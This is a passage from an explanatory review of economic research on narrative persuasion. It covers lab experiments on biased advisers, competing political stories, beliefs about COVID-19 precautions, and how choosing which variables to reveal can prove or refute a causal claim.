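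Advisers who knew the truth rarely sent a story whose percentages exactly matched the record, while those who didn't know it sent such stories much more often. Barron and Fries suggest that the informed advisers feared a perfect match would look suspicious coming from them, since a true chance of success seldom matches ten years of results exactly.

### What a rival story changed

After the June 2023 rounds, the same people played five more rounds with a computer as a second adviser. The human adviser saw the computer's story before writing their own. The investor then saw both stories, without knowing which came from the computer, and had to choose the one with the more accurate figure for the new chief executive.

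The computer always gave the true figure for the new chief executive, and in the first round the rest of its story was also true. In the other four rounds, it either chose the best-fitting supporting numbers or picked them at random. The random numbers fitted worse, so Barron and Fries could test the effect of a better fit while keeping the record and the main claim the same.

- When the computer's story fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's story.
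- Human advisers responded to the computer's fit. When the fit index of its story was higher by 0.1, the index of theirs was higher by about 0.03.
- Advisers also became less ambitious. Going from the worst possible rival story to the best moved a biased adviser's claim about 5 points away from the figure he wanted the investor to believe. This estimate is uncertain, and in one of the two versions of the analysis it falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

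All three changes are in the direction that Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts, but they are less sharp than predicted. In the theory, the better-fitting story always wins. Barron and Fries's estimate of how erratically investors chose implies that even the best possible story would beat the worst possible one only about four times in five. The advisers seem to have expected about this much error. An adviser who thinks he may lose to a worse-fitting story also has to care what the rival claims, and he should play safer when the rival's claim would hurt him badly.

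When the computer told the whole truth, investors chose the human's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. The figure comes from 180 choices, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and a third of the human advisers were trying to help. Still, hearing the complete truth next to a made-up alternative didn't let investors recognise it.

Better fit doesn't guarantee a better estimate in this game either. For the record in the table, averaging over every possible year of change and every pair of success rates gives the new chief executive a 66% chance, while the best-fitting story gives 83%. An adviser who wants a high estimate can offer that story, and no rival can offer one that fits better. If investors go by fit, they will choose it over the story of an adviser who wants to be accurate.

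The experiment did not test the most pessimistic prediction. Investors never heard from two self-interested advisers with opposing interests, because the computer always gave the true figure. They also had to choose one of two stories, so they could not ignore both and return to 50%. Because every story had to give each chief executive a single success rate, nobody could claim that a mixed record had been inevitable.

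### Attempts to protect investors

Barron and Fries tried three protections in March 2022, each with 90 advisers and 90 investors. All three used the version in which advisers knew the truth. In that version, investors with biased advisers were off by 15.3 points on average.

| Protection | Change in the average error |
|---|---|
| Telling investors what their adviser was paid for | 0.7 points lower |
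| Asking investors for their own explanation before they heard the adviser's | 0.5 points higher |
| Hiding the ten-year record from the adviser | 0.1 points lower |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The last result is surprising, since an adviser has to see the record to fit an explanation to it.

Disclosure greatly narrowed the gap between the estimates of investors whose advisers had opposite biases, so investors were clearly more sceptical. But about 30% of the stories that biased advisers sent were true, and sceptical investors discounted those as well. Disclosure cut the average error by about 1.6 points when the adviser lied but raised it by about 2.4 points when he told the truth, although the increase could be due to chance.

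So disclosure may have failed because these advisers had real knowledge that investors lost by distrusting them. If the adviser knows nothing that the listener doesn't, distrust does the listener much less harm. To test this, Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered a follow-up that compares the version in which both sides have the same record with three others. In the first, investors give their own estimate before hearing the adviser. In the second, they see the adviser's incentives. In the third, they see the incentives and also get an explicit warning that biased advisers may distort their messages and have no extra information. The registry entry gives no results. The planned sample of 720 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 2.7 points from the original 4.8, so the study could easily miss a protection that removed less than about half of the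 persuasion.

It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from the explanations. In June 2023, Barron and Fries showed 180 people the adviser's full explanation and another 180 only the figure for the new chief executive. On average, the full explanation brought investors no closer to the adviser's claim than the bare figure did. Explanations with the best-fitting supporting numbers brought them about 1 point closer than the bare figure did, while those with the worst-fitting numbers left them about 3 points further away. But these advisers had known the truth, so investors had a reason to take the bare figure seriously.

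Investors who doubted the adviser's figure may still have adopted his way of dividing up the data. Barron and Fries found that results after the year when he said the change happened had more influence on investors' estimates, even after accounting for people's tendency to pay more attention to recent years.

Batmanov and Galaty (2026), in *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, are running an experiment that separates these effects. It varies whether advisers know more than the decision-makers, whether advisers can give only a recommendation or also write an explanation, and whether the two sides want the same thing. It is due to finish at the end of 2026.

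## Adding a rival adviser when the most hopeful explanation wins

Rival advisers who compete to offer the explanation that best fits the data can push a listener back to what she believed before she saw it. If she instead picks the most hopeful explanation, she ends up with a forecast that is too optimistic, and she may keep switching from one such forecast to another. In Eliaz and Spiegler's theory of political argument, each adviser offers a story together with a policy, and the public picks the pair with the best predicted outcome. The chosen policy then becomes part of the record that the public uses to predict the outcome under the next story.

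### How a policy wears out its own story

In their foreign-policy example, where a hostile regime falls half the time whatever the policy, doves treat nationalism as a lever and hawks treat its weakness as an opportunity. Each story's forecast of regime change depends on a, the share of past episodes with a hawkish policy:

- dovish policy, under the dovish story: 1 ÷ (2 − a)
- hawkish policy, under the hawkish story: 1 − (a ÷ 2)

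The hawkish forecast is the share of all episodes in which nationalism was weak. It falls as hawkish episodes accumulate, because only hawkish episodes can produce strong nationalism. The dovish forecast is the share of weak-nationalism episodes in which the regime fell, and it rises as weak nationalism becomes rarer.

The two forecasts always multiply to 50%, so they tie when each is √0.5 (about 71%), which happens at a = 2 − √2 (about 59%).

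Suppose the record has 50 hawkish and 50 dovish episodes, regimes keep falling exactly half the time, and each new government follows whichever story gives the higher chance of success. The hawkish story starts ahead, by 75% to 67%. After 21 hawkish governments in a row, the hawkish share of the record reaches about 59% and the dovish story takes the lead. One dovish government then puts the hawkish story back ahead. From then on, there are about seven hawkish governments for every five dovish ones. The public expects a 71% chance of success each time, but the actual rate is 50%.

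Neither story can drive out the other, because each story's forecast for its own policy is accurate only when every past government has followed that policy. If every past government had been hawkish, the hawkish forecast would be the correct 50% and the dovish forecast would be 100%. If they had all been dovish, the figures would be reversed. So the side that has been out of power longest can make the biggest promises.

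In Eliaz and Spiegler's definition of *equilibrium*, every prevailing pair of story and policy must imply at least as good an outcome as any other available pair, given the record, and the hawkish share of the record must equal the average of the prevailing policies. They prefer to interpret the mix of prevailing policies as alternation over time, though it can also describe a public divided at one moment.

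### Compromise policies

The 71% applies to pure policies. In the full version of the example, a policy is a mixture, such as a hawkish line 60% of the time. The public prefers an even split, and its loss from any other mixture is k × (distance from 50%)². The hawkish side proposes a hawkish line 50% + (18% ÷ k) of the time, and the dovish side proposes one 50% − (18% ÷ k) of the time. If k is 1, these are 68% and 32%, and the hawkish side prevails about 74% of the time. The long-run hawkish share is still 2 − √2. But the forecast for each side's mixture is only 59%, because each mixture includes some of the policy that looks worse under the story.

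In their 2018 working paper, Eliaz and Spiegler claim that both stories survive for every k above about 0.35, but their formulas support this only up to about 2.06. With a larger k, even the hawkish side proposes a hawkish line less than 2 − √2 (about 59%) of the time, so the record never reaches the point where the two stories tie, and the hawkish story prevails permanently. At k = 4, policy settles at 55% hawkish. The stories therefore alternate only if the public is willing to move some way from its ideal policy.

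### Checking the stories

A public that compared forecasts with how often regimes actually fall would reject the hawkish story and keep the dovish one, because only the dovish diagram's forecasts are right on average.

Eliaz and Spiegler calculate that if k is 1, the public would then spend half its time on the ideal even split and half on a policy that is hawkish only 34% of the time. The average hawkish share would drop from 59% to 42%. A sensible check would catch one of the two false stories, and policy would move from 9 points too hawkish to 8 points too dovish.

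A listener could see that both diagrams are wrong by checking each against the other adviser's figures. In the figures behind the hawkish forecast, when nationalism was weak, the regime fell more often under a hawkish policy than under a dovish one, which the dovish diagram rules out. In the figures behind the dovish forecast, nationalism varied with policy, which the hawkish diagram rules out.

Eliaz and Spiegler point out that she might then distrust all such stories, or she might decide that since every story is wrong, she may as well keep the one she likes. The comparison is also impossible if the two sides use different variables, because neither side's figures are then relevant to the other's diagram.

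### When advisers can choose the variable

The foreign-policy example has only one extra variable, but the 2018 paper also has general results for advisers who can choose from many. The version Eliaz and Spiegler published in 2020 defines equilibrium in essentially the same way.

If people had only accurate diagrams, everyone would choose the ideal policy. Suppose instead that advisers can use false diagrams, as long as these are right on average, and can find variables to favour either side. The public then splits between exactly two policies, one on each side of the ideal, even though everyone wants the same things and has the same data. The public never settles on the ideal because a small departure from it does almost no harm, while the false gain from a story grows in proportion to the departure. Some departure therefore always looks worthwhile.

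When each side can add one variable of its choice, both use a lever story. An adviser's best variable takes one particular value whenever the government used his policy or the outcome was good. For the doves, that value is weak nationalism. Hawks could use the economy, if it was in ruins whenever there were sanctions or the regime fell. In the trade debate, protectionists would pick a variable like imports from China, and free traders one like industrial exports.

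Opportunity stories beat lever stories if the public doesn't check whether a story is right on average and doesn't much mind extreme policies. When each policy has been in use half the time, an adviser can promise at most 75% with an opportunity story and 67% with a lever story. Both sides then switch to opportunity stories and propose extreme policies.

Each side's best opportunity story uses the variable from the other side's best lever story. Hawks talk about weak nationalism, which was the doves' lever. Doves could say that the regime's economy is already collapsing, so now is the time to hold back. An adviser answering a rival's story may therefore be able to keep the same variable and change only the causal arrow.

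Eliaz and Spiegler later applied the same idea to the press in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, where outlets try to keep their audiences hopeful because hopeful audiences stay engaged. False stories appear whether there is one outlet or several competing ones, and competition can leave some consumers worse off.

### Stories about who is in power

So far the public has acted as one person. In *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, Eliaz and colleagues divide it into groups that like different policies. A group's support for a platform is the chance of a good outcome according to the platform's story, multiplied by the group's enthusiasm for the policy. The platform with the most support from its coalition governs.

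They allow three main kinds of story. In the true one, policy causes outcomes. In a "denialist" story, outside forces cause them, and in a "tribal" story, they depend on which groups are in power.

One of their examples is a carbon tax, and made-up numbers can illustrate how denial can work. Suppose that climate outcomes are good whenever the tax is in force and bad otherwise. One group's enthusiasm for the tax is 2, another group's enthusiasm for having no tax is 3, and neither cares much for the other's policy. If everyone believed the true story, support for the tax would be 2 × 100%, or 2, and support for having no tax would be 3 × 0%, or 0.

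The opposition says instead that the climate depends on outside forces, so its supporters expect good outcomes as often as the record shows them. If the tax has always been in force, that is 100% of the time, so the opposition has support of 3 and wins. Once it abolishes the tax, outcomes get worse and it can promise less. The two sides balance when the tax is in force two-thirds of the time, since the opposition's support is then 3 × 67% = 2, equal to the other side's. The opposition's hopeful message depends on results that the tax produced, so if the tax disappeared for good, its supporters would soon expect no good outcomes.

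The earlier wealth-tax example, in which a coalition promises that keeping its rivals out will by itself reduce inequality, is a tribal story. Eliaz and colleagues find that the number of false stories grows as political representation becomes more fragmented, and that these stories crowd out both the true story and the policy it supports. Greater polarization in what groups want can have a similar effect.

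Two related theories change other parts of the set-up. In Levy, Razin and Young's *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (2022), some voters stick to a simple model that omits relevant causes, and populism keeps coming back. In *Competing Models*, by Montiel Olea, Ortoleva, Pai and Prat, regressions with different explanatory variables compete. As Eliaz and Spiegler describe it, the regression that prevails is the one with the highest expected payoff once it is fitted to a sample. If the payoff comes from accurate prediction, the most hopeful model is the one that makes its holder most confident.

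### Beliefs about COVID-19 precautions

Most of this work is still theory. *Competing Narratives in Action* (Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2024) is one test outside the laboratory. It uses a survey that followed nearly 9,000 American adults through up to 29 rounds between March 2020 and July 2021. Participants rated how well eight precautions, including masks, hand washing and avoiding restaurants, protected them from COVID-19. They also reported which precautions they had taken in the past week and how likely they thought they were to catch it in the next three months.

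Angrisani and colleagues counted "somewhat effective" and "extremely effective" as belief in a precaution, and every other answer as disbelief. On this measure, 65% of participants changed their minds at least once about whether avoiding restaurants was effective, with an average of 3.6 changes per person. Belief rose when people thought the risk of infection was rising and fell when they thought it was falling. Believers were also more likely to have avoided restaurants (81%, against 26% of disbelievers).

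Fox News cast doubt on precautions, while public health officials recommended them. The study's combined estimates imply that people who followed both had about 35% higher odds of changing their minds by the next round than people who followed only the officials, and about 9% higher odds than people who followed only Fox. These are correlations, so the differences may arise because people who were already undecided looked at more sources.

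To explain the swings, Angrisani and colleagues adapt Eliaz and Spiegler's theory. Some people always believe that precautions work. The rest choose the more hopeful of two stories, that precautions work or that only the spread of the virus matters. Suppose the risk of infection is 10% without a precaution and 6% with it, and half the population takes it, so the overall risk is 8%. Someone who thinks the precaution is useless expects an 8% risk and no inconvenience. Someone who believes in it and takes it expects a 6% risk plus the inconvenience. The hopeful person therefore believes in the precaution only if the inconvenience is worth less than 2 points of risk, although the precaution really removes 4. The general rule is

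inconvenience ≤ benefit × (1 − share of people taking the precaution)

The more careful other people are, the more attractive it is to think that care is pointless. A new wave increases the benefit of care and brings people back to believing in it, provided that the inconvenience of being careful varies enough from person to person.

The theory reproduces the waves in behaviour, accounting for 62.2% of the variation over 12 months in how many people avoided restaurants, but a simpler version in which everybody always believes in the precaution accounts for 61.7%. Angrisani and colleagues also had to scale up the measured benefit to match the levels in the data, because people thought their risk was far higher than the infection rate. So the evidence for hopeful choice has to come from the changes in stated belief, which the simpler version can't produce.

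Those changes depend on how people understood the question. When there is little virus around, someone might call a precaution ineffective and mean only that it isn't worth much at the moment. Angrisani and colleagues checked this by asking how effective condoms are against HIV, and how effective the tetanus vaccine is, for people at various levels of risk. About 75% called these precautions effective even when the risk was tiny, which suggests that people don't usually base their answer on the current risk. The count of changes may still be too high, since someone who hovers between two neighbouring answers can be counted as switching sides each time, though random hovering wouldn't follow the waves of infection.

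The study also estimates that infections would have been 2.5% to 4.6% lower if every disbeliever had believed in the precautions, and 24% lower if everyone had been made to take all eight precautions for 16 months. If deaths had fallen in the same proportion as infections, universal belief would have prevented 15,000 to 28,000 of the roughly 605,000 American deaths by July 2021.

These figures leave out infections that each infected person passes on, so they could be too low. They could also be too high, because they come from comparing people who took precautions with people who didn't. People who avoided restaurants may have been safer for other reasons, such as working from home. Only four of the eight precautions were linked to a clearly lower chance of infection, and hand washing was linked to a slightly higher chance after adjusting for the other seven.

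### Who can afford to be hopeful

Eliaz and Spiegler defend their assumption by arguing that one citizen has almost no influence on policy, so she loses almost nothing by holding a pleasant but wrong belief. If a bad foreign policy would cost her $1,000 and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, voting for the pleasant story costs her a tenth of a cent on average.

Ambuehl and Thysen's laboratory experiment does not test the argument about voters, because the participants' own choices decided what they earned, unlike a voter's. The cautious participants are therefore not evidence against it. Most of those who followed the higher promise had probably misread the advisers' separate forecasts, and voters usually hear about policies through separate forecasts too.

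Showing voters what each policy would do if the other side were right would help those who are confused, but not those who simply prefer the pleasant story.

The argument may apply even to COVID-19, where someone who wrongly dismisses a precaution can catch the disease. People who avoided restaurants were on average only 1.7 percentage points less likely to report an infection over the following three months, so a wrong belief about restaurants may have done many people little harm.

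For an official who decides the policy himself, by contrast, a wrong belief does as much harm as the wrong policy, and the regime will fall half the time whatever his advisers promised him. If he answers for the outcome, the evidence on fit and caution probably predicts his behaviour better than the theory of hope. Hope can still affect his decisions if he answers to voters before the results are in, because he then has a reason to follow the explanation they like even if he doesn't believe it.

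Even when the official sticks to the right policy, his critics can offer the public something that sounds better. Suppose he works out that foreign policy makes no difference to the regime and keeps to the even split that the public would want if it knew this. The record then stays at 50% hawkish, and at that share his critics can use the hawkish story to promise a 75% chance of regime change.

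## Proving or refuting a cause by choosing which variables to show

An official who wants to correct a false story often has to convince people that one thing doesn't cause another. The theory in *Causal Persuasion* suggests that this can be much harder than spreading the false story.

Burkovskaya and Starkov assume an adviser who knows the true causal diagram and wants the listener to believe that one variable causes another. He chooses which variables to tell her about and proposes a diagram connecting them. He can't falsify anything, because once she hears of a variable, she sees exactly how it relates to every other variable she knows of. But she doesn't think about variables nobody has mentioned, so he can mislead her by leaving some out. He also prefers to mention as few as possible, since finding and explaining them takes effort.

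The *naive* listener accepts any diagram that agrees with the data. If union members earn more than other workers, she'll believe a union that tells her joining will raise her pay. The *sophisticated* listener accepts a cause only if it appears in every diagram that agrees with the data. She wouldn't be convinced by the union, because high earners may be more likely to join. Neither listener accepts a causal link between two variables that are unrelated in the data.

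### How independence rules out diagrams

Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. A causal diagram implies that certain variables are independent, either overall or among cases where some other variable has the same value. A diagram agrees with the data if the data show all of these independences and no others.

The listener can work out which diagrams survive in three steps:

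1. Join two variables with a line if they stay related whatever else she holds fixed.
2. Look for three variables in a row whose ends have no line between them. If the ends are unrelated until she holds the middle one fixed, the middle one is a common effect, so both arrows point into it.
3. Give any remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a loop, or a common effect that the data don't show.

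Some lines may still have no direction. With only two variables, the line between them never gets a direction, which is why a correlation alone can't convince a sophisticated listener.

### A false proof that an MBA pays

In Burkovskaya and Starkov's main example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. People with MBAs earn more, but the degree has no effect. Ability and social skills raise earnings and also make people more likely to get an MBA. Job experience raises earnings too, but is unrelated to who gets the degree.

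An invented example shows how the school can prove its false claim. Of 800 people, half are able, half have social skills and half are experienced, and the three traits are independent. The high earners are the people with at least two of these traits. MBAs go to 90% of the people with both ability and social skills, 50% of those with only one of the two, and 10% of those with neither. As a result, 280 of the 400 people with MBAs are high earners (70%), compared with 120 of the 400 without (30%).

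The school runs a campaign saying that experience and an MBA together bring higher pay. The employee now looks at experience as well and finds two things:

- Of the 400 experienced people, 200 have an MBA, and so do 200 of the 400 inexperienced ones. Experience and the degree are unrelated.
- Among high earners, 190 of the 300 experienced people have an MBA (63%), and so do 90 of the 100 inexperienced ones (90%). Experience and the degree become related once she holds earnings fixed.

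The inexperienced high earners are so likely to have MBAs because they must have both ability and social skills.

Earnings stay related to both the degree and experience whatever the listener holds fixed, so she draws a line from earnings to each. She can point the two arrows in four ways. In three of them, earnings cause the degree, experience or both, which would make the degree and experience related overall. They aren't, so the only diagram left is degree → earnings ← experience. Even a sophisticated listener therefore concludes that an MBA raises earnings, although sending any of these 800 people to business school would not change their pay.

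The campaign correctly rules out that high earnings lead people to get MBAs, but it doesn't rule out that something else causes both, a possibility the employee never considers.

### When one or two variables are enough

The school needed one extra variable. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that one is enough whenever the adviser can find a variable that affects the outcome and is unrelated to the supposed cause. This holds whether the causal link is true or false, as long as the outcome doesn't itself affect the supposed cause.

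If he can't find such a variable, he can use two unrelated variables that affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Suppose a central bank wants to show that inflation drives its interest rates. It can use foreign demand and supply disruptions, such as wars. These are unrelated but become related when the listener holds inflation fixed, so both must point into inflation. If interest rates also pointed into inflation, holding inflation fixed would make supply disruptions and interest rates related too. In this example, supply disruptions and interest rates become unrelated when inflation is held fixed, so the arrow must run from inflation to interest rates.

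In either case, the adviser should claim a direct link and say nothing about how the cause works. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove this for worlds where two causes of the same thing are always unrelated unless one directly affects the other. In such worlds, describing the steps in between adds variables and never makes the proof easier.

No choice of variables can persuade a sophisticated listener that a true cause is really the effect. If high earnings really led people to get MBAs, experience would be related to the degree, because experience raises earnings, and the school's campaign would fail. Whichever variables the adviser reveals, if any diagram fits the data, at least one that fits keeps every true direction among those variables, so the listener can never rule out the truth.

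An adviser can sometimes exploit a naive listener's small mistake to overturn a correct belief. Suppose inflation raises interest rates and causes wage demands. The listener is right about interest rates but thinks wage demands cause inflation. The adviser mentions a labour law that affects wage demands but is unrelated to inflation. If wage demands caused inflation, the law would be related to inflation too, so her causal diagram must be wrong. She discards all of it and accepts his replacement, in which interest rates cause inflation and inflation causes wage demands. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this persuasion by nitpicking. It depends on her discarding the whole diagram, and they accept that a listener who dropped only the refuted arrow would be harder to persuade.

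They don't estimate how often suitable variables exist. In one of their examples, the adviser has to reveal an arbitrarily long list of variables to prove a true cause. If one particular variable is missing from that example, no list is long enough. So a link is sometimes very easy to establish, but empirical economists, who spend much of their time trying to do so, know that it often isn't.

### Why a link is harder to refute

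Now suppose the employer doesn't want to pay for an MBA and tells the employee that the degree makes no difference. In the invented numbers, the share of high earners depends on what she holds fixed:

| Group | High earners with an MBA | High earners without |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 30% |
| Able people | 82% | 58% |
| Less able people | 42% | 18% |
| Both ability and social skills | 100% | 100% |
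| Only one of the two | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

If the employer mentions only ability, the employee still sees that people with MBAs earn more than equally able people without them. She adds ability to her diagram but keeps the arrow from the degree to earnings. If the employer also mentions social skills, she can compare people who are equal in both, and the difference disappears. If there were a third common cause that nobody mentioned, some difference would remain and she would keep the arrow. To remove a link completely, the adviser must reveal enough variables to account for all of the correlation.

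Burkovskaya and Starkov think this helps explain why people still believe that immigration causes crime. Immigration and crime are correlated, largely because immigrants settle in cities and poorer areas, but the causal studies the paper cites find no effect on overall crime. Someone spreading the story only has to mention the correlation, while a rival trying to show there is no causal link has to bring in settlement patterns, local economic conditions, the age of the population and whatever else matters.

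Sometimes there is only one common cause. In the 1940s, the American doctor Benjamin Sandler argued that sugar caused polio in children, and sales of ice cream and Coca-Cola fell sharply in Asheville, North Carolina, where he practised. Polio and ice cream sales both peaked in summer because warm weather increased demand for ice cream and also drew children to pools and rivers, where the disease spread. Once the weather is taken into account, ice cream and polio are independent, so the data no longer suggest a direct link. But the diagram ice cream → warm weather → polio implies the same independence. The listener rejects it because she already knows that ice cream doesn't cause summer.

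Burkovskaya and Starkov contrast this with the familiar point, which they trace to Hume, that general claims are hard to prove and easy to refute. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. The two cases are more alike than this contrast suggests. "The degree affects earnings" says only that an effect exists. "The degree has no causal link to earnings" is the general claim, because it says that every part of the correlation has some other source, and it is hard to prove for the same reason as the claim about swans.

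### Correcting a false story

A rival can refute the claim that an MBA raises earnings by mentioning a scholarship lottery, without listing every common cause. Winners are more likely to get an MBA, but winning is unrelated to earnings. If the degree raised earnings, winners would earn more, so the claim must be false.

The employee still sees that degrees and earnings are related, and she doesn't consider hidden causes, so by the same steps as before she concludes that high earnings lead people to get MBAs. The employer has replaced one false story with another, which is easier than telling the truth. She makes the same decision as she would if she knew the truth, because both the truth and the new story imply that she shouldn't enrol.

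A rival who disputes that immigration causes crime might point to a foreign war that sent refugees to some places, and show that crime there was no higher as a result. In the theory, this refutes the claim but leaves the listener believing that crime attracts immigrants, which could lead her to support another mistaken policy. The rival can avoid this by saying that something else affects both immigration and crime, even if he can't name all of it. A listener like the one in Burkovskaya and Starkov's model wouldn't accept that, but a real one might.

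With more than one adviser, the order in which they speak matters. If the school speaks first and tells the employee about experience, the employer can no longer rely on the lottery alone. The data on experience fit only if the arrow runs from the degree to earnings, and the data on the lottery fit only if it runs the other way, so no diagram of these four variables agrees with all the data. Because the theory requires an adviser to propose a diagram that does, the employer has to reveal both ability and social skills. Likewise, if the employer speaks first, the school can't use experience. An agency that reveals the two common causes at the start protects the employee from both false stories.

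So the first adviser has the advantage here. Burkovskaya and Starkov argue that the last adviser has it if listeners judge explanations by how well they fit the data, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory. In their theory, a belief changes only when new data refute it, and a refuted belief never comes back.

The first adviser's advantage depends a lot on the rule that nobody can refute a diagram without offering another. An employee who heard about experience and the lottery would have good reason to doubt both advisers. Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that if she allowed for a hidden cause when nothing else fitted, she would conclude that something unseen affects both the degree and earnings. The advisers' opposite false stories would then have led her to the truth, though neither adviser named a common cause.

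### What changes if the listener suspects hidden causes

A more cautious listener would allow for hidden causes from the start. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) explains that she could still conclude from the three-variable pattern that the middle variable doesn't cause either of the others. She couldn't conclude that either of them causes it, since hidden variables could produce the same pattern.

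For this listener, the school's campaign shows only that earnings don't cause the degree. The lottery pattern has the degree in the middle, so it shows that the degree doesn't cause earnings, but she doesn't then conclude that earnings cause the degree. Refuting the claim that the degree causes earnings is now easier than establishing it, because one variable is enough to refute it but not to establish it.

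Mani and colleagues show that four variables, in the pattern the central bank used, can still establish a cause. If two unrelated variables point into a supposed cause and become unrelated to the outcome once that cause is held fixed, no hidden variable can account for the link between cause and outcome. The MBA example fails this test. Lottery winners needed less ability to get the degree, so they earn less on average than other people with MBAs, which means the lottery is related to earnings when the degree is held fixed. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) adds that the pattern proves such a cause only if the way people got into the sample hasn't distorted the data, so an alumni survey answered mostly by successful graduates would not qualify.

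People do think of hidden causes, but this doesn't always make them more cautious. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a typical experiment in which participants learn that 80 of 100 patients who took a medicine recovered, as did 16 of 20 who didn't. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, yet the average participant thinks the medicine works. In a similar experiment, participants assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness, which let them keep believing in the medicine. Burkovskaya and Starkov's naive listener would have rejected the medicine because it is unrelated to recovery.

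### What changes if the data are limited

A real listener, unlike Burkovskaya and Starkov's, has only a sample. Ambuehl and colleagues note that researchers use significance tests to decide whether variables are independent. These tests can easily miss a weak relationship, and the adviser's proof may depend on that error.

Studying takes time, so people with MBAs might have a little less job experience than others. Suppose 45% of people with MBAs are experienced, compared with 55% of people without one. The school's proof would then be invalid, because it requires experience and the degree to be unrelated. But a survey of 200 people, half of them with MBAs, would find no significant difference about seven times in ten at the usual 5% threshold. In those cases, the employee would conclude that the two are unrelated and might accept the proof.

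Such errors are common in simulations. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) reports that independences that the true diagram doesn't imply can appear very often in finite samples. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) finds that weak relationships of this kind limit how quickly and accurately neural networks can recover causes from data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of the field, reports that guarantees for finite samples often require relationships that are clearly different from zero.

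Even with unlimited data, two effects of the same cause can cancel out. An MBA might raise pay by teaching skills and lower it by taking two years away from work. If the two effects were equal, degrees and earnings would look unrelated, and both of Burkovskaya and Starkov's listeners would conclude that there is no link. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that experiments should take priority over tests of independence, because methods that start with those tests wrongly remove real causes when effects cancel.

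A larger sample also can't distinguish a chain from a common cause. Ni describes methods that use information other than independence, such as the shape of the random variation, and can sometimes identify the direction of a cause from two variables alone. But these methods need their own assumptions, and hidden common causes can make their results wrong too.

Burkovskaya and Starkov also leave out experiments, which would often help the rival more than another list of variables would. If the employer chose by lottery which employees to send for an MBA and later compared winners' pay with losers', it could estimate the degree's effect without knowing what else affects earnings.

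## Allowing for an adviser who controls the timing, the data or the audience

In most of the cases so far, the data came first, the adviser chose an explanation that fit the data, and one listener heard it. Some advisers can also explain a result before it arrives, design the test that produces it, or tell different people different things.

### Explaining a result in advance

Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, considers a politician, Bob, who wants voters to accept him as president whatever result officials announce. Before the count, one voter thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is the legitimate winner. She will accept him if she puts the chance above 50% afterwards. She has heard two explanations of how the count works, the first from officials and the second from Bob's party:

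- *Fair count.* Officials announce the true winner 99% of the time.
- *Rigged count.* If Bob really wins, officials announce his victory only 1% of the time. If he really loses, they announce his victory half the time.

When the result arrives, she adopts the explanation that fits it better:

| | Officials announce that Bob won | Officials announce that Bob lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the fair-count explanation | 70% | 30% |
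| Fit of the rigged-count explanation | 16% | 84% |
| Explanation she adopts | Fair count | Rigged count |
| Her belief that Bob is the legitimate winner | Over 99% | 82% |

Her belief rises from 70% in both cases because she drops each explanation when it would lower her belief. This couldn't happen if she kept to one explanation and updated by Bayes' rule, because her possible later beliefs would have to average to her prior. If she kept to the fair-count explanation, an announced defeat would lower her belief to 2%. If she kept to the rigged-count explanation, an announced victory would lower it to 4%.

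She treats victory as something she had expected with 70% probability, and defeat as something she had expected with 84% probability. These fits are inconsistent because they add up to 154%, and under any single explanation they would add up to 100%.

The same two explanations have the opposite effect on a voter who starts at 30%. She accepts the rigged-count explanation after an announced victory and the fair-count explanation after a defeat, and her belief in Bob falls below 1% either way. The turning point is a prior of one in three. Aina proves that such a turning point always exists with two states, two results, and explanations that point in opposite directions after each result. So voters who hear the same explanations and see the same result can move further apart in their beliefs.

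### How far explanations in advance can go

Aina's limit on what the adviser can achieve uses movement, the largest ratio of posterior to prior. The adviser picks the belief he wants the listener to hold after each possible result. If she has no explanation of her own, he can produce that set of beliefs if, and only if,

1 ÷ movement after the first result + 1 ÷ movement after the second + … ≥ 1

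Half of the proof is short. The probabilities that any one explanation the listener has heard gives to all the possible results add up to 1. For each result, she adopts an explanation that fits at least as well as that one, so the fits of the explanations she adopts add up to at least 1. Each of those fits is at most 1 ÷ movement, so the sum above must be at least 1. Aina also proves that suitable explanations exist whenever a set of beliefs passes this test.

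For the voter who starts at 30%, reaching 50% is a movement of 50 ÷ 30, or 1.67, and 1 ÷ 1.67 is 60%. Two results give 120%, which is above the 100% needed, so Bob could have won her over whatever the result with a different pair of explanations. The highest belief he could give her whatever the result is 60%. He couldn't make her certain whatever the result, because the sum would be only 30% + 30%. He could make the voter who starts at 70% certain whatever the result, because the sum would be 140%.

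The adviser can shift beliefs further when there are more possible results. With two results, he can raise belief to 50% every time only if the prior is at least 25%. With ten results and an explanation ready for each, a prior of 5% is enough.

He can also remove the limit by getting the listener to consider a result that will never happen. Suppose Bob's party persuades the 30% voter that officials might cancel the election. One explanation is that officials will announce Bob's victory if he wins and cancel if he loses. The other is that they will announce his defeat if he wins and cancel if he loses. Each explanation makes the other's announcement very unlikely, so whether officials announce victory or defeat, only one explanation fits, and it makes her almost certain that Bob won.

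A listener with a default explanation has more protection, because the earlier limit applies to each result separately. Pat's default gives a high year a fit of 35% and a low year a fit of 65%. With his prior of 20%, the broker can raise his belief to 57% after a high year and 31% after a low one. The average of the two, weighted by how often Pat expects each kind of year, is 40%. To do this, the broker has to say both that good funds always have high years and that good funds always have low years. Aina shows that, with such a listener, an adviser who speaks in advance can produce the same beliefs as one who waits for the result. Speaking early may also make the adviser more believable, since a voter may distrust a claim of rigging that she first hears after a defeat.

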